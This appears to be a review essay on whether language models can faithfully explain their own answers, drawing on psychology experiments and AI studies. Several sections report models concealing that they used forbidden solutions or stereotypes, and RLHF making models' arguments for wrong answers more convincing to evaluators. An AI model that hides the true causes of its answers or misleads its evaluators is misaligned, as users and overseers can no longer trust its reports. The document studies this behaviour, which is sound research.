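In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed how well people can report the causes of their own behavior. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly favored the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings' quality, and none mentioned the position. A language model does much the same thing when it favors whichever option comes first but explains its choice by praising that option's content.

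Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's reports with the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the situation, and found them very similar. They concluded that people often explain themselves by applying common theories about what usually causes such behavior. When the theory fits the case, the report is correct, but the person has no special knowledge of the cause.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that language models may do something similar to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain lesions sincerely give coherent but false reasons for their actions. The swap experiment supports part of this comparison, since outsiders' explanations were nearly as useful as the models' own. But a report can resemble an outsider's guess and still be true. Nisbett and Wilson had independent evidence that many of their participants' reports were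 wrong, whereas the explanations in the swap experiment improved predictions.

### Whether models can predict themselves better than others can

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions of its own behavior with a second model's. As in Karvonen and colleagues' test, they trained the first model to answer questions about its own behavior and the second on the same facts about the first.

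Most questions were about simple properties of a short response. For example, the model might see the beginning of a sentence and have to name the second character of the text it would write next. Before training, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The table compares the results after training with those from two similar tests by Li and colleagues. Each percentage is the share of correct predictions.

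| What the models had to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model predicting it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 3.1 70B's responses | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | Binder and colleagues |
| Properties of GPT-4o's responses | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | Binder and colleagues |
| Whether Llama 3.1 70B would change its answer under influence | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) | Binder and colleagues |
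| Effect of removing a hint on Qwen3-8B's answer | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | Li and colleagues |
| Effect of replacing some of Qwen3-8B's internal activity | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | Li and colleagues |

More training data didn't close the gap in the first row, because GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at about 35 percent. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time, although it hadn't been trained to predict the new behavior.

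Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model would compute its response internally, then read off the property it was asked about, such as the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a movie review. It would also mean that a model could predict its response without necessarily being able to identify the reasons for it. Similarly, a shopper might predict that she would choose the stockings on the right without knowing that their position was the cause.

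The third row is closest to a self-explanation, because the models had to predict whether something like being asked "Are you sure?" would change an answer. Here the model had no advantage over the outsider. Li and colleagues found a large advantage with hints, but only after training. Untrained Qwen3-8B was exactly right 8.9 percent of the time and rarely predicted that the hint mattered. With the same pair of models, Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage on CHIVE's more varied edits.

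*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model might predict its own behavior better than another model does just because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. Binder and colleagues tested pairs of models in both directions, which rules out the explanation that one model is better at predicting in general. But a model could still predict itself well because no other model resembles it so closely.

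Another result from Li and colleagues makes this possibility more credible. They trained several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B, giving each model the feature itself as input. A judge model gave Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions 76.2 points out of 100, those of its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, 77.0, and those of the less closely related Qwen3-8B 70.3. Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B, so their advantage over Qwen3-8B on this task seems to come from similar internal activity. In these experiments, even Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of itself came from a retrained copy describing the original model.

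### Knowing the direction but not the threshold

Users can also ask a model what would have changed its answer. A model that judges a patient to be at high risk of heart disease might say that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such statements from seven models. They built three datasets of 1,600 to 1,936 cases, each containing every combination of a few features, such as a house's area and number of bedrooms. They recorded each model's decision on every case, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each answer.

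When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped the answer every time, but its changes were larger than necessary by an average of 16, 42 and 50 percent of the full range of the three datasets. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time.

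When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income dataset, the share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all models and datasets, only 14.9 percent of the answers gave the smallest change that worked. Inconsistent decisions don't explain these failures. For one model, 91.4 percent of the unsuccessful changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question.

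Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more can flip the answer by describing a mansion. Finding the smallest change that flips it requires information about this particular model's threshold, and the models mostly failed to find that change. Harry Mayne writes in a blog post about the study that the models' reasoning included no attempt to predict their own decisions, and that prompting them to do so hardly helped. He suggests that training rewards models for learning about the world but does little to reward learning about themselves.

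Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied whether models know which feature mattered most. Models from four families chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, with each option rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each model then named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers also fitted a formula to each model's earlier choices:

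log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f.

Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A, d_f is A's lead over B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight the model seems to give f. The attribute whose product β_f d_f most strongly supports the predicted choice counts as the driver.

The formula predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, and the attribute that the model named matched the driver 61.0 percent of the time. A model that gives a reason for its own choice can match the driver only when the formula predicts that choice, so the highest possible match rate was about 80 percent. When the formula did predict the choice, the named attribute matched about three-quarters of the time. That is not very impressive, because the chosen option was often better on only one or two attributes. If the ratings were evenly distributed, picking at random among the attributes where the chosen option was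 better would match around 60 percent of the time.

Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes had similar influence. The model and the formula disagreed in 42 percent of those cases, compared with 11 percent when one attribute clearly dominated. To see which was right, Freedman and Toni removed attributes in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the attribute that the formula rated most influential changed the choice in 59.2 percent of them, and removing the one that the model had named changed it in 36.0 percent. The models often named an attribute that affected the choice, but a formula based on their past choices was a better guide to which attribute mattered most.

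### Judging explanations by other standards

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by their faithfulness and also by their actionability, which is how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. A medical model, for example, could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Researchers would then measure whether doctors made faster or more accurate decisions with the explanations than without them. This differs from a test of simulatability, which measures how well people can predict the model's output.

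*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* defends self-explanations on different grounds. It argues that people who ask "Why did you say that?" usually want reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, not a description of the mechanism that produced it. People can't report their own neural activity either, and nobody concludes that they can't explain themselves.

The comparison with neural activity leaves out an important kind of reason, the factor a decision depends on. When Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan applicant and approved another who differed only in religion, its decision depended on religion. That reason is neither a description of the model's internal activations nor a good argument for the decision. The corrupt finance minister who cites child obesity is hiding the same kind of reason, and people could understand it without a brain scan.

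## Whether more appealing explanations are more accurate

Readers can often judge a model's self-explanation only by how convincing it is. That helps only if convincing explanations are true more often than unconvincing ones. Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between plausibility ratings and precision, but studies of readers and of models suggest that the relationship depends on the subject.

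### How much probability people give up for simplicity

Simplicity is one source of appeal, and Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured how people weigh it against probability. Students diagnosed an alien, Treda, who had sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the soreness and a Humel infection only the spots, so having both would also explain Treda's condition. When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 percent found Tritchet's syndrome the most satisfying explanation.

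That is a sensible choice if all three diseases are equally rare. If each affects 1 alien in 15 independently, only 1 in 225 has any particular pair. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had Tritchet's syndrome, while 610 and 620 had the other two:

P(Tritchet's syndrome) = 50/750 ≈ 0.07

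P(both other diseases) = (610/750) × (620/750) ≈ 0.67

The pair of diseases was ten times as probable as the single disease, but 39 percent of students found the single disease more satisfying. Across all eight versions, students chose as if they had multiplied the odds of the simpler explanation by about 4. Each student answered only once, so this figure describes the group, and some students may have ignored the numbers while others calculated correctly. Lack of mathematical skill doesn't explain the result, because 69 percent solved a similar probability problem on the next page, and those who did were not significantly more likely to choose the pair.

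Choosing the simpler explanation also seemed to distort people's memory of the evidence. In a third experiment, students saw pictures of individual aliens with their test results instead of totals. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable as the single disease, students who chose the single disease later estimated that 19 percent of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8 percent. The true figure was about 7 percent.

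The preference for the single disease mostly disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for the students. In one version, 50 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, the single disease, and about 73 had both of the other diseases. Among students who had to work out the 73 themselves, 61 percent chose the single disease, compared with 17 percent of those who were told it. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made less difference, since 46 percent still chose the single disease. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when the probabilities are hard to see. The probabilities are usually hard to see for readers of a model's self-explanation, who have no table showing how often the model favors the first option or a particular gender.

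However, people don't always prefer simpler explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the strongest preference for simplicity in cases like Treda's, where either one cause or two could explain two separate effects. The preference was weaker when either one cause or two causes together could explain a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement.

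### Irrelevant neuroscience

Irrelevant details can also make an explanation more appealing. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by a good or bad explanation, with or without logically irrelevant neuroscience. Their paper, *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, reports that people favored the explanations that included the neuroscience.

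In one study, non-experts were quite good at telling good explanations from bad ones, but irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to them, according to an article on the website of the American radio station KNKX (2013). Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* praises the study but points out that nobody can say whether the change in ratings was large or small.

A model could produce a similar effect by writing that its "attention layers" gave an applicant's debt a high weight. This sounds like a measurement of the network, but the model can write it without measuring anything.

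### Choosing an explanation by its style

There is also evidence that appeal can point to the truth. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, built a system called IBE-Eval, which chooses between two explanations without checking whether their facts are right. It uses questions about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers. A language model first writes an explanation supporting each answer as a series of if-then statements. IBE-Eval then scores the two explanations on four properties:

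- Consistency: GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into a logical programming language, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premise.
- Parsimony: the system counts the rules that the proof needs (its depth) and the nouns that appear in the explanation but not in the question or answer (its drift). Lower counts are better.
- Coherence: another model scores how strongly the "if" part of each statement supports the "then" part, and the system averages these scores.
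- Uncertainty: a further model measures hedging, such as "probably" and "might be". Less hedging is better.

A regression model, fitted to a small set of examples, combines the scores and picks the explanation with the higher total. The table shows the range of results for explanations by GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on two sets of questions. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Basis for the choice | Correct choices |
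|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 51–55% |
| Proof depth alone | 53–67% |
| Concept drift alone | 57–67% |
| Coherence alone | 56–66% |
| Uncertainty alone | 56–70% |
| All of these together | 70–77% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 43–63% |
| Human judges | 90–100% |

Consistency was nearly useless because the models could construct a valid argument for either answer. The other scores helped because explanations of wrong answers tended to contain more hedging, steps and assumptions. Human judges did much better, but they were the researchers themselves and could use their knowledge of what causes what, which IBE-Eval lacks.

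The scores may work partly because a model writes weaker explanations for causes it rates as less likely. If it rates rain as a likelier cause of a wet lawn than a passing car, it will probably argue less well for the car. This would help with self-explanations only if a model's false accounts of its own answers were weaker in the same way. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was short, logical and free of hedging.

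IBE-Eval also solves an easier problem than checking a self-explanation. It compares explanations of two different answers about the world, only one of which is correct. Checking a self-explanation requires comparing explanations of the same answer, several of which may be good arguments for it. The study used models that are several generations old, and newer ones may write equally smooth explanations for right and wrong answers.

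### Explanations of causes the model can't see

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* reports experiments in which a model's explanations were often wrong even though its actions worked. Its author, Camilo Chacón Sartori, had Claude Opus 4.5 tune two kinds of system. In each round, the model read measurements, explained what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result.

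| Task | What the model could see | Changes that helped | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making compiled programs run faster | Indirect signs of what the processor was doing | 72% | 41% |
| Improving the training of a small image classifier | Direct measures of error and stability | 60% | 90% |

An explanation counted as correct if the measurements changed as it predicted. In one compiler experiment, the model predicted that processing several values at once would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor must fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed. In the other task, the model correctly attributed unstable training to a change of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, but its remedy raised the classifier's error score from 0.77 to 1.17.

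Chacón Sartori concludes that coherent explanations hide both kinds of failure, but he never measured coherence. He treated it as constant because the required output format made the model connect its observations, hypothesis and action in every round. However, a model can fill in every field without the entries agreeing. Dalal and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested the logic of each explanation and found that it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

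Another reason for caution is that the study covers only two tasks, which differ in much more than what the model could see. The gap between helpful changes and correct explanations was +31 points in one task and −30 in the other, a difference of 61 points (95 percent confidence interval: 33 to 91). In a further compiler experiment that varied how many past rounds the model could see, the average share of helpful changes was at most about 33 percent, compared with 72 percent in the main results.

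The explanations also concern compilers and image classifiers, not why Claude chose a particular change. Still, a model can plausibly explain a system better when it can observe the relevant causes. A model explaining its own answer can see the whole prompt, but the evidence that it can observe its own computation is mixed.

### Explanations that match human judgment

Researchers can measure the plausibility of a self-explanation by comparing it with what people would have said. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had three small models sort 200 food-recall notices by type of hazard and label 200 movie-review excerpts as positive or negative. After each answer, the model named the words or phrases that had influenced it most.

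The researchers compared these with phrases that people had marked as important and with calculations of each word's influence inside the network. They also tested faithfulness by hiding words one after another, starting with the supposedly most important. If an explanation is faithful, the answer should change after only a few words are hidden.

On the recall notices, the models tended to name the same words as people, and their choices correlated with one of the internal measures. On the reviews, they sometimes named exactly the phrases that people had marked and sometimes entirely different ones, and their choices did not correlate with the internal measures. In the hiding test on the recall notices, the models' phrases were among the most faithful explanations, but so were the phrases chosen by people, who had no information about the models.

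Randl and colleagues therefore argue that these self-explanations are faithful because they mimic human judgment. If a notice mentions salmonella, that word will probably determine how both a person and a model classify the notice. The model can name the right word by repeating what a person would say, without observing its own processing. Plausibility is a good sign of faithfulness in such a case, but not when the model relies on something people wouldn't consider.

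A faithful explanation can also differ from the one a person would give. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) found that agreement with human explanations depended heavily on the length of the text and the complexity of the task, although the models still picked out words that affected their answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) recommends measuring faithfulness alongside agreement with people. An explanation that does well on both suggests that the model relied on the kind of evidence a person would use.

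Randl and colleagues also asked the models to rewrite each text so that their answer would change, altering as few words as possible. The table shows how often the rewrite worked.

| Model | Food recalls | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 7B | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 94% |

Llama sometimes replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli", another biological hazard, so the notice stayed in the same category. The Gemma models sometimes just put "salmonella" in bold. These edits targeted a word that mattered, but they were inaccurate explanations because they would not have changed the answer.

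*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) expanded the same team's earlier study to three tasks and models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It reports that self-explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully and accurately follow the models' decision process. When a model names phrases to explain its answer, the paper describes them as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

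For rewrites, they recommend generating several varied attempts and keeping one that changes the answer. If each attempt had an independent 29 percent chance of working, nine attempts would give a 1 − 0.71⁹ ≈ 95 percent chance of at least one success. The model's new answer shows whether a rewrite worked, regardless of how convincing the rewrite looks.

### Reports that follow the expected story

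*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether models' reports about themselves change when only the surrounding story changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected each attempt for a different reason. With each action, the model described its state in words and rated how aversive that state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

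The models could also use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to neutral. It had no effect on the task, which no model completed in any of the 200 runs. After a model used the tool, the aversiveness rating fell by an average of 1.17 points by the next action. In one example, Opus went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. In every model, the rating fell less after the model used a neutral tool for checking the system's status, and in Opus it didn't fall at all.

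The tool's description influenced the ratings more than its reply did. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the reply neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points.

The ratings might have fallen even without the tool. Its description invited models to use it when they noticed "strain", so their ratings may have been unusually high at that moment. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because ratings also rose less over entire sessions in which the soothing tool was available.

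Szeider acknowledges that reading about a reset may instead have changed something inside the models, and that their reports may have accurately reflected this change. To limit this ambiguity, he ran a version that instructed models to base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding. The effect persisted in two of the four models, even though their submissions were still failing and using the tool therefore gave them no reason to lower their ratings.

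The reports are about a model's state, not its reasons for an answer, so they are only indirect evidence about self-explanations. But they show that a model's account of itself can change to fit a plausible story, such as feeling better after a reset, even when the facts it is supposed to report haven't changed.

### Which virtues indicate truth?

People find explanations appealing for many reasons, some of which may be better signs of truth than others. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanatory values, which scientists prize in practice, from explanatory virtues, which reliably indicate truth. They developed this framework for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers in that field have produced two contradictory but apparently valid explanations of how the same model performs a task.

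Many of the virtues have mathematical definitions. In the table, E is an explanation, and the last column applies the framework to a person reading a model's self-explanation.

| Virtue | Definition | What the reader needs to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | E contains no contradiction | The explanation |
| Simplicity | E posits few entities, has a short description, or could come from a short program | The explanation |
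| Accuracy | P(known data given E) is high | The answers it is meant to explain |
| Co-explanation | E makes several observations more probable together than separately | Several answers |
| Fruitfulness | P(new data given E) is high | Answers to new questions |
| Being hard to vary | No small edit to E would improve its balance of accuracy and simplicity | The explanation and the answers |

For two observations x₁ and x₂, co-explanation is

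log [P(x₁ and x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))].

Suppose a model chooses the first of two options, then again chooses the one listed first after someone swaps them. One explanation is that it always favors the same position, though we don't know in advance which one. Under this explanation, each choice has a probability of 0.5, and so do the two choices together, whereas two independent choices would have a joint probability of 0.25. The co-explanation score is therefore log(0.5/0.25), or log 2, which a reader could not calculate from one choice alone.

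An explanation has the last virtue if it can't easily be adjusted to fit contrary evidence. Claude Sonnet 4's explanations of its two loan decisions do badly by this standard, because a small change in wording made the same debt fit the opposite decision.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. Simplicity is the only one of these that a reader can judge from the explanation alone. Fruitfulness concerns answers that weren't used to construct the explanation, so tests of simulatability measure something close to it.

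Defining virtues as signs of truth doesn't prove that any particular property is such a sign, so Voltaire's objection still applies to each property on the list. The evidence for simplicity is mixed. IBE-Eval's parsimony scores helped it choose correct answers about everyday events, but the students in Lombrozo's study gave simplicity too much weight even when they had the numbers they needed to correct themselves.

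### When appeal is informative

An explanation's appeal is evidence that it is true only if true explanations are more likely to be appealing than false ones. Suppose that, for food recalls, 80 percent of true explanations and 50 percent of false ones seem convincing. A reader who starts at even odds should then raise her probability that a convincing explanation is true to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent. Suppose that, for mental arithmetic, only 20 percent of true explanations but 80 percent of false ones seem convincing, because the true method is strange and the false explanations describe methods taught in school. She should then lower her probability that a convincing explanation is true to 20 percent.

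These figures are invented, but they show that the same quality can be evidence for an explanation in one subject and against it in another. Combining such subjects could produce a correlation near zero between appeal and accuracy, even if appeal were quite informative within each one.

Appeal is most useful as a guide to accuracy when readers can check the causes for themselves. Lombrozo's students mostly gave up the simpler explanation once they knew how many aliens had both diseases. Programmers who can rerun a model with one sentence removed can likewise learn which kinds of explanation tend to pass that test. Over time, their sense of what sounds right might become more reliable, as Walker thinks happens with scientists.

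Appeal is also a useful guide to accuracy when the cause of an answer is something people would normally give as a reason. "Salmonella" meets this condition for a food recall, and preeclampsia met it when Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested checking a patient's vision. A cause that influences people's decisions may still not meet it. An applicant's religion can affect a human lender's decision, but lenders rarely give it as their reason, so an explanation that cites only debt will sound more normal than one that also cites religion.

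## Training explanations for approval and for prediction

If the people or reward models that rate a chatbot's responses give higher scores to explanations that sound normal, training will make such explanations more common, whether or not they are true. The premise that training selects self-explanations for their appeal depends on this happening. Some researchers have instead trained models by rewarding explanations that help a reader predict the model's answers.

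### What a reward model can't see

A reward model computes a score from a prompt and a response, without using the language model's internal activity or its answers to altered prompts. Suppose one language model weighs the evidence and another picks whichever option comes first. If both answer the same prompt with "Option A has the most support," they get the same score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that a reward model that scores only the text cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from post-hoc rationalization.

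If the reward model merely couldn't tell true explanations from false ones, it would reward both equally. Training favors the false one only if the reward model also scores it higher. Suppose a model that favors the first option admits this in 60 percent of its responses and writes "Option A has the most support" in the rest, and the reward model always scores the second explanation higher. If a developer samples four responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response contains the admission only when all four do, which happens 0.6⁴ ≈ 13 percent of the time. Training the model on such choices would push it to admit its bias less often.

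According to the survey, Chua and Evans (2025) found that models fine-tuned with reward models that score the whole chain of thought preferred unfaithful responses to faithful ones, for every model and hint they tested. The survey also reports that models trained with rewards only for outcomes learned to exploit a misleading signal more often but did not become more likely to admit it. A preference for appealing reasons can't explain this second result, because the training didn't score the reasons.

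### The math book

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested what happens when a reward model gives the true explanation a low score. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra questions, each with a "math book" that listed the question and two others. The book included solutions to the question and to one of the others, and they told the model not to use them. In a second task, they asked the model to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker's service, and told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

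To test whether the model followed its instructions, the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". On the algebra questions, the solution raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of responses that acknowledged using it rose by only 1.6 points. So the model was already using the solution without acknowledging it before the researchers trained it further, although its developers had already given it preference training.

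The reward model scored correct answers above wrong ones and penalized responses that admitted using the solutions, so correct answers that didn't mention the solutions scored best. When the researchers sampled 16 responses and kept the highest-scoring one, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. At least some of the extra correct answers didn't come from copying, since the accuracy lead over the model without the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. On the pronoun task, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7 to 72.4 percent, and admissions rose by less, from 23.3 to 30.3 percent.

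Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable and the other less probable, without reinforcement learning. For each training question, they sampled ten responses and paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest.

They also gave the reward model information about the cause of each answer. They ran the language model again without the solution. If the model had been right only with the solution, they added a sentence to its original response saying that it had used the book. The reward model then scored the response with this sentence included.

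The table shows how often the model gave an answer that depended on the forbidden information without admitting it.

| Task | Reward model | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After DPO with causal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math book | 8 billion parameters | 24.8% | 25.7% | 22.8% |
| Math book | 27 billion parameters | 24.8% | 27.2% | 23.6% |
| Pronouns | 8 billion parameters | 13.7% | 13.2% | 7.4% |
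| Pronouns | 27 billion parameters | 13.7% | 20.8% | 12.3% |

Only one of the increases from ordinary DPO is large. When the researchers took the majority answer from 16 samples, the effect on the math task was clearer, and the rate rose from 27 to 34 percent with either reward model. On the pronoun task, the smaller reward model slightly reduced the problem. So preference training can make explanations less faithful, but whether it does depends on which responses the reward model scores highly.

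The causal information helped in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary DPO, but it did not specifically reward honesty. The researchers added the admission to every response in which the solution had mattered, even if the response had already disclosed it. This penalized using the book, so a model could improve its score by obeying the instruction. That seems to have partly happened on the pronoun task, where the model's answers came to depend less on the profession. Admissions usually became more common too.

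In both tasks, a model that explains its answer honestly has to admit that it broke a rule, which gives the reward model an obvious reason to score the explanation lower. Most conversations contain no such rule. A model that follows a professor's opinion may have broken no rule, so the experiment doesn't show that preference training would teach it to omit the professor from its explanation.

### More convincing arguments for wrong answers

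An older study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), is often cited as evidence that preference training teaches models to mislead people. Programmers had ten minutes to judge whether each program a model wrote was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the programmers' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent, although the model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct.

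The researchers rewarded the model in this experiment for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because they had noticed that people checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average. In a second experiment, with questions about long stories, the reward came instead from a preference model trained on chatbot users' ratings. Evaluators' error rate on those questions rose from 40.8 to 48.2 percent after training. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

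These were arguments that an answer was right, not reports of what caused the answer, so they are only indirect evidence about self-explanations. They suggest that training for approval can make an argument more coherent without making it more truthful.

Even that conclusion is now less secure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training setup had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but had no way to check it. When they reran the original setup, the model ended up giving the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

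They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, so the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. But they did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they retrained the model in only one of the original study's three settings. For the programs, they found that the setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check. Nobody has yet shown whether the increase from 31.3 to 45.7 percent would still occur with a corrected setup.

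The flaw that Chandna and colleagues found is normal for self-explanations. A reward model judging an argument about a story could be given the story, but one judging a model's explanation of why it chose option A usually has nothing to check the explanation against. The sentence that Ferreira and colleagues added provided something to check it against.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that preference training increased both approval and misleading language. After training, more than 80 percent of responses received the top rating, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements all became more common in a test with a marketplace scenario. These faults are again in the models' answers, not in their explanations of why they gave those answers.

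### How explanations change during training

Mayne and colleagues measured the net share of a simulator's mistakes that explanations removed, using Olmo 3, a family of models with published versions from successive stages of training. This share rose overall during post-training, the stages after pretraining, at both model sizes they tested, although fine-tuning on examples of following instructions lowered it. In the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons at length, the share was highest at the end, at 34.3 percent. These results are evidence against the view that training mainly selects explanations for appeal, which should make them more convincing without making them more faithful.

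The rise doesn't necessarily mean the models became better at reporting their own reasons. In Mayne and colleagues' other tests, explanations written by other models provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so Olmo may just have become better at explaining such decisions in general. They also caution that other model families might not show the same pattern. Still, preference training evidently doesn't have to make explanations less useful for prediction.

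*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found a less favorable pattern for a different failure, in which models silently depart from the task they were given. In a controlled training run, fine-tuning on examples accounted for 8.7 points of the problem, and DPO added 11.5. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers did not remove it. Such models also fail to tell the user something important, but the paper measured their behavior rather than their explanations of it.

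These results support a limited version of the premise. Preference training can strengthen a convincing false explanation when raters dislike the true one, but its overall effect on faithfulness can be positive. Such explanations probably don't originate in preference training, since Arcuschin and colleagues found rationalizations in a model with only pretraining.

### Rewarding explanations that a simulator can use

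Developers can keep the machinery of preference training and change what counts as the better response. Sun, for example, proposes sampling several chains of thought for a question, scoring each with a faithfulness measure, and using the best and worst as a pair for DPO. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a simulator's predictions as the measure. Their method works as follows:

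1. Pair the inputs. In the main version, one prompt contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the other is the same question without it. All questions have two options.
2. Run the model on both prompts.
3. Show a simulator the hinted prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, and ask it to predict the model's answer without the hint. The chain of thought passes if the prediction is right.
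4. Rewrite the failures. An untrained copy of the model revises the chain of thought to say that the hint influenced it, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to produce the chains of thought that passed and avoid those that failed, then repeat for up to six rounds.

The last step minimizes the loss

L = −R log p(good) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(bad) + ε),

where p(good) and p(bad) are the model's probabilities of writing a passing and a failing chain of thought with its answer. The first term falls as the good text becomes more probable, and the second rises as the bad text does. The small constant ε prevents the logarithm from becoming infinite. The weight R is larger when the chain of thought changed whether the simulator was right, compared with a second simulator that saw only the answer.

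Rewriting supplies examples of honest explanations that the model rarely produces. If 80 percent of first attempts pass and rewriting fixes 90 percent of the rest, 98 percent of the questions end up with a good example (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98). In van Fraassen's terms, rewriting adds the true explanation to the set of candidates before training selects it.

In one example, a woman ate a donut that her husband was saving, and the user mentioned that they thought this was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b wrote that eating it was minor and answered accordingly. After training, it wrote that it would have judged the act unacceptable but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". It gave the same answer both times, and that answer still depended on the user's opinion. Hase and Potts deliberately penalize the model only for failing to make a hint's influence clear, not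 for following the hint.

Their score for hints was the geometric mean of two rates, how often the simulator correctly identifies hints that changed the answer and how often it correctly identifies hints that didn't. As with Cheah and colleagues' correlation, a model that always attributed its answer to the hint would score zero. Training gpt-oss-120b raised this score by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On one of them, the simulator's detection rate rose from 12 to 87 percent, with fewer than 3 percent false alarms. Another model, Qwen3-235B, scored 11.1 points higher when given a description of the test but no training, which suggests that some of the needed information was already available.

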